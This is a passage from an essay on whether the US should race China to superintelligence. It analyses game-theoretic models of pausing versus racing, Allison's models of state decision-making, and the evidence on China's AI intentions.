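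- σ (sigma) is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the more the result depends on luck.
- s is the chance that the winner's AI is safe. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 percent when they are level. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.2, B is 0.75 and the odds roughly double, so if the two countries are level, the one that races wins 68 percent of the time.

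To get a country's expected payoff, multiply its chance of winning by s − (1 − s)C, using its own s. Then multiply its chance of losing by s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C, using the rival's s, and add the two. Comparing these payoffs gives two thresholds for C. If L is the country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it should match a rival's pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and should pause even while its rival races when

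C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

Take W = 1, so that the winner takes everything, with s = 0.85, σ = 0.2 and two countries that are level. The first threshold is about 0.76 and the second about 2.16. The payoffs for three values of C are:

| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | Races alone | Both race | Pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.350 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.245 | 0.199 |
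| 3 | 0.500 | 0.272 | −0.025 | 0.015 |

When C is 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A race is the only stable outcome, meaning the only one in which neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. Roussel and colleagues call any such situation "Preemption". When C is 1.2, the game is a stag hunt, which they call "Trust". When C is 3, each country should pause whatever the other does, which they call "Safe Harmony".

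A fourth situation, or "world" in Roussel and colleagues' terms, appears when one country is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 73 percent of the time if both countries make the same choice. The leader should pause if the laggard does, whatever the value of C, and should pause even if the laggard races once C is above 0.70. The laggard will match a pause only if C is at least 1.57, and will pause alone only if C is above 3.63. If C is 1.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which they call "Subversion".

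In the model, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race, which is the situation defenders of racing warn about. It still has a 56 percent chance of finishing first, and if it does, its AI is safe. Its expected payoff is 0.48 if it pauses and 0.44 if it races too.

The leader can do this because, in the model, a country that pauses can still win. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt to maximize safety, but in their formulas a pausing country beats a racing rival 32 percent of the time when the two are level. If both pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence.

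Suppose instead that pausing means stopping, so that a country that pauses alone is certain to lose. Against a racing rival, racing is better at every value of C, because a country that stops gives up its chance of winning without making the rival's AI any safer. Two equal countries could still keep a mutual pause, but if each values it halfway between winning and losing, as in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, C has to be at least 2.33 instead of 0.76. So the model gives a good reason for a leader to slow down and take more care, but it doesn't show that a country should stop alone.

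The results also depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the thresholds for two equal countries rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.59 and 8.86, because cutting corners is more tempting when it reliably wins the race than when luck decides. Reducing the prize W from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser still gets something, lowers the σ = 0.2 thresholds to 0.23 and 1.22. Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited at present, and argue only that it grows as governments come to fear losing control more.

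### The gain from going faster

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, describes the same choice with fewer variables. Two countries developing AGI each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the one that keeps the normal pace finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

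A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the normal pace raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this value is more than c and a stag hunt if it is less.

Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. Two countries have even odds if they make the same choice, but a careful country has only a 25 percent chance against one that accelerates. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points whatever the other does, for an expected gain of 0.25 × 8 = 2. Both countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma unless the expected harm from the added risk is above 2. They could also escape by narrowing the gap between first and second place. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise the value of second place from 2 to 6, the gain from accelerating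 would fall to 1. The gap depends partly on what the winner promises to do and whether anybody believes the promise, though defenders of racing tend to treat it as a fact about the technology.

Once the rival accelerates, a country incurs c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its choice. Abraham and colleagues therefore also find that a country should accelerate if it believes its rival will. They admit that this could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They add that going faster might not help at all, because a follower can benefit from the leader's work and small accidents could cause a public backlash that slows the country down.

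### Whether punishment can work in a race that ends

In all these games the countries choose once, but real countries can change course, which can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats this year may lose the other's cooperation next year. By the folk theorem, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation if the players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

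A defender of racing can object that the race to superintelligence has a final winner, so it is not this kind of game. Once one side has a decisive strategic advantage, the other has no next round in which to punish it. The threat of punishment is therefore empty, and both sides should race now.

This objection matters only in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat while the other holds back, so neither needs the threat of punishment. If the chance of disaster is above the dividing line, the countries need to reassure each other, which they can do in a game they play only once.

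The fact that the race must end some day is also not enough to show that racing beats pausing. Experimenters usually imitate an endless game by ending it at random. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), AI agents play 200 rounds, and after each round from then on there is a 75 percent chance of another. The game will almost certainly end within twenty more rounds, but because another round is always possible, players still have future payoffs to lose.

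It is harder to answer the point that a cheat can end this game by winning it. Abraham and colleagues built a version of their model in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Both keep to the normal pace, but if either ever accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If the countries' earnings along the way are the same whatever they do, restraint lasts as long as

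c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

In the one-shot game, c had to be greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). Now it only has to be greater than a fraction of that, because a side gains from cheating only if AGI arrives before the other side responds.

With the same numbers as before and c = 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent in each round, two countries that always hold back expect 6 each. A country that cheats has a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives at once, which is worth 7 to it on average. Otherwise it faces an open race, worth 5. Cheating is therefore worth 5.2, less than 6, so both countries hold back. They would do the same at any chance below 50 percent per round. Punishment can thus sustain restraint in a race with a final winner.

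The model makes restraint easier to sustain than it would really be, partly because it assumes that AGI is no more likely to arrive in a round when a country accelerates. Without that assumption, restraint can still survive in this example if the chance that anyone reaches AGI before the other side reacts stays below 50 percent. If the cheating country were certain to be the one that reached it, the limit would fall to 25 percent. A round represents the time it takes a rival to discover cheating and respond, so the agreement is safer when that time is shorter.

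The second assumption is more doubtful. In the model, a round of cheating brings no lasting advantage, so the race that follows starts level. In reality, a country that had cheated for a year might enter that race with better models and more chips. If it then had a 75 percent chance of finishing first in the open race, cheating would be worth 7 overall and the threat of punishment would not deter it, however unlikely AGI was in any one round. With these payoffs, restraint lasts only if the cheat's overall chance of finishing first is below about 62 percent. Defenders of racing should use this form of the objection. It depends on whether the side that kept its word could catch up, which varies with the kind of cheating. Copying stolen model designs, for example, takes less time than building power stations.

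Countries also earn money from AI before anyone reaches AGI. Abraham and colleagues find that if AGI is a long way off, these earnings determine the outcome, and restraint lasts only if two careful countries earn more before AGI than two that accelerate. Faster development might well earn more, since it produces better products sooner.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player gets 2 per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 if both develop it safely. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. If nothing ever went wrong, both players would be better off in the unsafe race, which game theorists call a deadlock. But the risk of disaster builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance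 of avoiding disaster. The unsafe players therefore do worse than the safe ones once the total risk is above about 13 percent. Below that, both players are better off racing than both being safe, so those who say they have no choice but to race would be racing because they prefer to.

Repetition can also intensify competition. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side sabotages the other. Competition becomes more intense when Root adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, or the chance to strike first. Conditions for cooperation can appear once he includes existential risks that accumulate over time. This supports the defenders' claim that repetition alone doesn't solve the problem,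 though enough danger can change the outcome, as in the one-shot games.

A rival can punish a cheat while the race is still under way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and they compare the result to nuclear deterrence. If the threat worked, it would no longer matter that there is no next round. But a RAND researcher doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that anyone would believe it, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* adds that a huge prize makes deterrence less stable, because it gives countries a reason to act first. Without a believable threat of sabotage,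 the only punishment left is to start racing as well, which deters a cheat only if the other side can still catch up.

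## Is the rival a single rational player?

In every game described so far, "China" or "the United States" makes a choice, as if a country were one person. Political scientists call a state treated this way a unitary actor. For the rival to be one, its government must rank the possible outcomes in one consistent order, so that it knows how much risk of disaster it would accept to win. It must have a roughly accurate idea of what superintelligence would do, because it would have no reason to race for something it didn't believe in. It must also be able to make its laboratories, armed forces and chip suppliers carry out its decisions.

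Consistency is harder for a group than for a person. Suppose three factions in a government are choosing between racing, slowing down and pausing:

- The security services like racing best, then slowing down, then pausing.
- The economic planners like slowing down best, then pausing, then racing.
- The scientific advisers like pausing best, then racing, then slowing down, because they think a half-hearted slowdown would give up the lead without making anyone safer.

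Each faction's preferences are consistent, but two of the three factions prefer racing to slowing down, two prefer slowing down to pausing, and two prefer pausing to racing. The government as a whole therefore has no first choice, so what it does may depend on which options it votes on first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always avoid such problems and also meet a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. The political scientist James Fearon cites the theorem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that even a superintelligence could not find a method that the theorem rules out. He adds that turning a brilliant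 idea for a weapon into a working weapon takes thousands of small decisions by people and departments that want different things and keep information to themselves.

A dictatorship does avoid the theorem's problem, because the group's ranking is the dictator's own and is as consistent as the dictator is. A defender of racing could say that the premise fits China better than America, because Xi Jinping can overrule everyone else. That reply would be fair if Xi had a settled view of superintelligence and everyone below him acted on it.

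### Allison's three models

The best-known criticism of treating a state as a unitary actor draws on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that most people explain such events by asking what the nation was trying to achieve. They assume it had one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. He called this the rational policy model, now usually known as the rational actor model, and proposed two other models alongside it.

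The Soviet missiles in Cuba show how the models differ. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two RAND specialists on the Soviet Union, asked why Moscow had put them there and tested each possible motive against the details. They rejected the idea that the Soviet Union was only probing American intentions, because it was installing medium-range missiles and also intermediate-range ones, which were more expensive and easier to see. They were using the rational actor model, in which the analyst assumes that an unexpected detail must serve some purpose and tries to find it.

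In Allison's second model, organisational process, large organisations following their routines produce what looks like a nation's choice. Someone using it would ask which Soviet organisations sent the missiles and what they normally did. The longer-range missiles might have been there only because they were part of a standard deployment. In his third model, bureaucratic politics, the result comes from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power. The longer-range missiles might then have been included to win some commander's support, and perhaps nobody in Moscow wanted exactly the mixture that arrived. These explanations are illustrations, but they show how much someone using the first model takes for granted.

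Allison compares foreign policy to a chess game that we can watch only on a screen. We assume that one player is moving the pieces to win. After several games, we might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is moving them, each following its own fixed plan. Or several players might be bargaining over each move. They might then agree to a rook move that helps lose a black knight because the loss leaves the black rook as chief guardian of the palace.

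People still argue about how well the models explain the crisis. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* contends that the 1999 edition of Allison's book neither explains the crisis nor solves some of the conceptual problems of the first edition. But even if the models only give us questions to ask about a government, they are useful. When somebody says that China has decided to race, we can ask who decided, which organisations would do the work, and who else had to agree.

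### Is Alibaba's plan China's plan?

In 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute cited the announcement as an example of why a moratorium would give China an advantage. That argument treats a company's plan as evidence of what a country will do.

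Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Chinese AI as an industry in which laboratories compete fiercely to survive. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so he knows the industry but may also have a stake in good relations. He says Alibaba let anyone download its Qwen models because it wanted to sell more cloud computing, while DeepSeek released its models to attract researchers. MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba is divided internally over whether to keep giving models away or protect its revenue.

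The Chinese state has other priorities. Its main planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, according to Transformer, and local governments have their own investment and jobs to think about. Chinese scientists disagree about what AGI is and how to build it. Several prominent ones, including Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. If they are right, much of the American effort to build bigger language models is misdirected. A government that hears such different advice will find it hard to form the clear view of superintelligence that the premise requires.

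Chips provide a better test, because the Chinese state and its companies have had conflicting aims over them. The United States decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. The Chinese government then required its companies to get approval before buying any, and remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggest that China had bought none by the time Graylin wrote in 2026. Graylin concludes that Beijing is slowing its own laboratories. Beijing has also pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

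A defender of racing can explain Beijing's refusal of American chips as a rational choice to accept slower progress now so that America can't cut off its supply later. That may well be right. But a government that expected a decisive contest within a few years, and thought a lead of months could settle it, would presumably let its best companies buy the best chips they could get. The assumption that a country is a single rational player becomes too easy to defend if we attribute a new goal to the country whenever it does something unexpected. If buying the chips would have been evidence that China was racing, refusing them should count as at least some evidence that it isn't, or that it is racing much more patiently.

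The Alibaba announcement is reasonable evidence that some Chinese company would continue if American companies stopped, and the argument against a unilateral pause depends on that claim. It is much weaker evidence about a mutual pause, because that agreement would be with the Chinese government, and Wu doesn't speak for it.

### A divided United States

Few people would mistake the United States for a single player. In September 2026 the heads of three leading laboratories called for a slower pace, and the White House refused. An analyst in Beijing who inferred American policy from the executives' statements would have wrongly concluded that the country was about to slow down.

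US officials also disagree about what they are racing towards. Biden's officials treated AGI as the finish line and tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Under Trump, Transformer reports, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology. He preferred to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Among companies, Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided".

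So the US government treated the same sale of chips to China as a loss in the race under one president and as a gain under the next. The country's interests can't have changed that much in a few months, but the officials and companies who influenced the president had changed, as Allison's third model would predict. And when Washington did allow the H200 sales, it was offering better chips to a rival that was behind, and China turned them down. Neither the offer nor the refusal makes much sense if the two countries are simply racing to superintelligence.

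Allison's second model also has an American example. The US military can take more than twelve months to certify an AI model for use at the highest security levels. Graylin cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, partly because certification could not keep pace with new releases. A country's labs may be months ahead of the rest of the world while its armed forces are more than a year behind those labs, a gap that is left out when America's lead is given as a single number.

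In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps and Karl Mueller see dangers in the division between companies and government. Kreps points out that commercial developers now lead much of the most advanced work, often with timetables and incentives that differ from those of governments. She fears that a company's competitive misstep could start an escalation that no government intended. Mueller notes that the US government has fairly little influence over what people believe about AGI, compared with companies that have strong reasons to oversell it to investors. Beijing may take their sales talk for national policy, just as Washington takes Alibaba's. Each country can treat the other as a unitary actor, and respond accordingly, even if neither is one.

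### How the race story reached Washington

If American policy is the outcome of bargaining, it matters who took part. Transformer traces the idea of an AI race with China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Also in 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

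Other companies soon used the story too. In 2018, the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He told senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The data-analysis company Palantir and Alexandr Wang's firm, Scale AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large defence contracts.

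People who were afraid of AI helped too. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, called in 2021 for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, was one of the people behind them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, key officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage.

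When Trump returned to office, the race became a reason for deregulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy proposal. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also launched a political fund, which raised over $100 million to back industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

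Transformer discloses an interest here. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy, including RAND. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the RAND programme behind Fearon's and Mueller's essays, and few people in this debate are funded entirely from other sources.

None of this makes the racing argument false. A company can profit from a true warning, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who gave this one believed it. But we should give less weight to agreement in Washington, because the generals, senators and officials who say that America is in a race to AGI got much of the idea from the same small group of companies and researchers. Their agreement may reflect good lobbying as much as anything happening in China.

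### Nested games

The people who decide for a country are also competing over elections, budgets and careers. Roussel and colleagues call these contests nested games because each takes place inside the larger game between countries. Their example is the American presidential election every four years, which can make a ruling party prefer a policy that helps it now over one that is better for the country in the long run.

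A leader's personal incentives can change what a country does even when everyone understands the game between the countries. In the stag hunt from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, each country does best by matching the other. The second row below shows the payoffs for a leader who would lose votes by holding back, because opponents would call it surrender to China. The lost votes subtract 3 from the leader's payoff for restraint. In the third row, voters want AI to slow down, so restraint adds 2.

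| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader who loses votes by holding back | 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Leader who gains votes by holding back | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The leader in the second row is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the rival does, although the country would be better off keeping an agreement. The leader in the third row always holds back, even when the rival races and the country would do slightly better by racing too. The numbers are invented, and voters may well forgive restraint if the rival shows it too. In that case, the loss of 3 would fall only on a leader who holds back alone. The game would still be a stag hunt, but the leader would have to be at least two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back, instead of one-third.

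It is unclear which row fits the United States. Politicians seem to believe the second does, but a majority in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted AI to slow down, which suggests the third. The answer depends largely on who is paying for the advertisements.

Leaders who face no elections play nested games too. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule. That makes him more willing to run risks in a nuclear crisis than his country's size would suggest. A ruler who thought superintelligence would secure or destroy his regime might likewise choose differently from the nation he is supposed to represent.

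American policy can also affect who wins arguments inside China. The US AI Action Plan opened by announcing a race for "global dominance". Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If China were a single player with fixed preferences, the plan's wording would have mattered much less.

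### Can a divided government deliver a pause?

Critics of the racing argument often point out that China is divided without considering that this also makes an agreement harder. A country can race with one capable laboratory and a government that doesn't stop it, but to pause, it has to stop every laboratory. If each of six laboratories independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying an order to pause, the chance that all six obey is 53 percent. Real laboratories don't decide independently, and one that disobeyed might soon be caught. Still, a government's promise to pause is worth little if it can't control its own companies, even if its leader is sincere.

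Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might likewise doubt Washington's ability to control AGI developed by an American laboratory. They might also wonder how long an American promise would last, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Companies that oppose a pause could try to outlast the president who agreed to it.

China may be better placed to enforce a pause. Its laboratories compete freely most of the time, but Graylin says the state can still direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. It used the H200 approvals to limit what laboratories could buy, which is one thing a government would have to do to enforce a pause. The approvals don't show that Beijing would restrain a secret military project, which it might want to keep.

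A divided rival is probably slower than a united one. No Chinese company has all the country's chips, and Transformer finds no concerted government effort to pool them, which it considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI on the American model. A slower rival gives the United States more time, and so more room for a limited slowdown. A defender who says that China is too divided to keep a treaty must therefore be careful about also describing it as a single-minded competitor that will exploit any hesitation. Both could be true if China's leaders can order a race but not a halt, but the defender would have to show that.

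Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe avoid the problem by treating companies as players too. In their essay for the RAND and Perry World House volume, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They think companies would join to win government contracts and stay in profitable markets. The cartel would require far less than a pause, and a company that expected to own superintelligence might not be tempted by a government contract. But the proposal at least gives those who would have to comply some incentive to do so.

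### When one player is close enough

Defenders of the premise can reply that every theory simplifies and this simplification works. Allison himself calls the unitary actor a "fruitful assumption" for many purposes. He also says the ideal case for the rational model is the missile crisis, in which a small group of men made decisions under the threat of national destruction. If the last stage of a race to superintelligence looks like that, a few people around each leader may decide everything. Roussel and colleagues use two players because so much of the world's computing power and AI talent is concentrated in two countries, though they note that their model leaves out nested games. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage assumes "for the purposes of simplicity" that companies and their governments will generally cooperate, and warns that further kinds of crisis could arise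 if that assumption fails.

Treating a country as a single rational player is good enough for working out what it would gain or lose from racing. It is much less reliable for predicting what the country will do. The racing argument depends on such a prediction, because a race requires somebody in China with both the motive and the authority to make it happen.

A stronger reply is that rivalry pushes different governments towards the same conduct. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, thought that a country's foreign policy shows "astounding continuity" whatever the motives and qualities of its successive leaders. He attributed the First World War to both alliances' fear that the balance of power was about to tip against them. On this view, disagreements within the Chinese government hardly matter, because any Chinese government would be afraid of falling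 behind.

American policy partly supports him. Biden and Trump disagreed about almost all AI policy, but both were determined to stay ahead of China. Yet they drew opposite conclusions about chips, so the shared fear of falling behind did not determine what either did. The precedent of 1914 is also a poor argument for racing, because powers on both sides acted on that fear and most of them were ruined by it.

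Defenders can also say that governments will take direct charge as the stakes rise. Companies make the decisions today, but Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, and a government that believed its survival was in question would be unlikely to leave AGI to a company like Alibaba. Brundage expects companies to keep the lead but rely more on government support, with at least some government agencies having their own frontier systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect private companies to remain in front.

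If governments did take control of the laboratories, the premise would become much more accurate. Each side would have something close to a single decision-maker with access to its laboratories' knowledge. But each government could also order its laboratories to stop, and the other side would have better reason to believe that the laboratories would obey.

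## Would the rival race whatever we do?

The fourth premise of the racing argument is that China would choose to race whatever the United States did. Defenders usually support it with evidence that China is racing now, which doesn't show what China would do if the United States paused. China could be racing only because the United States is, and stop if it stopped. China could also have little interest in superintelligence today and still take the lead if an American pause gave it the chance.

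### What the argument needs

A defender of the argument doesn't need the full premise to oppose a long unilateral pause, because China could overtake a stopped America just by continuing. Graylin thinks China is mainly trying to spread useful AI through its economy, but he also says its best models are only two or three months behind America's, down from 12 to 14 months. If he is right and Chinese companies kept up their present speed, they would catch up within three months of an American stop, whatever their motives. They might slow down without new American models to learn from, but America would still be ahead after a pause of several years only if they slowed a great deal.

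Whether China is racing still matters. A country that develops AI to sell products has less reason to skimp on safety than one that fears being conquered, and it would give up less in a mutual pause. Its plans may also depend on ours, contrary to the fourth premise.

Under the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give for a stag hunt, if the rival's choice doesn't depend on ours, we should hold back when there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will too. If our racing is certain to make the rival race, that threshold falls to one in five, because racing then earns us 1, while holding back earns 5 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't.

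Even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can be the better choice. If the rival is certain to race when we do, racing earns us 2. Holding back earns us 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, so we should hold back if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A defender of racing can fairly ask why the rival would hold back, since a rival with the same payoffs gains by racing once it sees us hold back. It would have to want something other than victory, or doubt that victory was worth the danger.

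### How declaring a race can start one

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. One country arms because it is afraid. Its neighbour can't see the motive, so it arms too, and the first country takes this as proof that its fear was justified. Both are now less safe, although neither wanted a fight.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. The second condition clearly holds for AI, because a model that finds holes in a bank's software so the bank can fix them can also find holes in an enemy's. The first also holds if superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else.

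AI is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count it the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are often wrong. Two governments can therefore disagree about which is ahead, and each can sincerely believe it is the one in danger.

With so little other evidence, a government may rely heavily on what the other side says. A Chinese official reading the American press in September 2026 would have seen President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg had recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in an August essay that Rendall and colleagues quote. The previous administration had been more discreet, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".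 The Chinese official would have had better evidence that America would race whatever China did than an American has about China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that declaring a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rival may decide that it must race to avoid domination, and it may conclude that a mutual agreement to hold back is impossible even when it isn't. If China did start racing for these reasons, defenders of the policy would naturally say that they had been right.

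The chip controls are a current example. Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China in November 2026, the week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, the new rules also cover Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The United States says it needs the controls for security. Graylin thinks they hold China back for now but also push it to make its own chips, which are still one or two generations behind. The controls may therefore strengthen China's motive to compete, even if they reduce its computing power in the short term.

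The security dilemma explains rivalry only between countries that mainly want to be safe. A country that wants to dominate will compete even if it feels safe, and a rival's restraint gives it a chance to get ahead. Jervis had earlier described these as two models of conflict. In the spiral model, the other side is hostile because it is frightened, so threats make things worse, while in the deterrence model it is ambitious and concessions encourage it. Critics of racing tend to apply the spiral model to China, and defenders the deterrence model. A Chinese build-up would fit either model, so we would learn more from seeing whether China slows down when America does.

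### The evidence on China

In his 2025 review *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, looked for signs that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no support for the idea in China's public rhetoric, its known investment or how it was concentrating its resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his conclusion that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

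Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. The advisers thought present methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought it unclear whether they wanted it. The leaders did want factories and offices to use AI, so that China could depend less on cheap exports. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption harder, through a programme called AI+. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

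Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. They think all this would be very unlikely in a real race.

Some evidence suggests that China is preparing to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that China had advised its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, for security reasons, and an announcement that the state-owned Bank of China would invest a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion). But the investment could be meant to spread AI through a large economy, which is expensive, and the travel advice could reflect only a worry about losing experts.

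The case that China isn't racing also rests on fewer independent sources than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and they also co-wrote the paper with Rendall, which finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's history of how American companies promoted the race. He may well be right, but these works should not count as four separate confirmations. They all use public evidence, which would not reveal a well-hidden project.

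The review also dates from 2025, and AI has advanced a long way since then. A government that thought AGI was remote in 2025 could have changed its mind by the end of 2026, so more recent statements matter.

In June 2026 Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later he said that countries must work together to keep it under human control, CBS News reports. He repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Chinese government's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Xi means it, he has his own reason not to rush. But his warnings also suggest that he takes powerful AI seriously, and a leader who thinks AI could escape human control may also think it could win wars.

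On the same day, Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and called for "the broad application of AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would expect this, but the speech is weak evidence for their view, because a leader who planned to dominate the world with superintelligence would be very unlikely to announce it at an economic summit.

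### What Beijing rejected

The Chinese government has given one fairly direct response to a proposal to slow down. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and called for "the open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). His remarks can easily be read as a refusal to slow down under any conditions.

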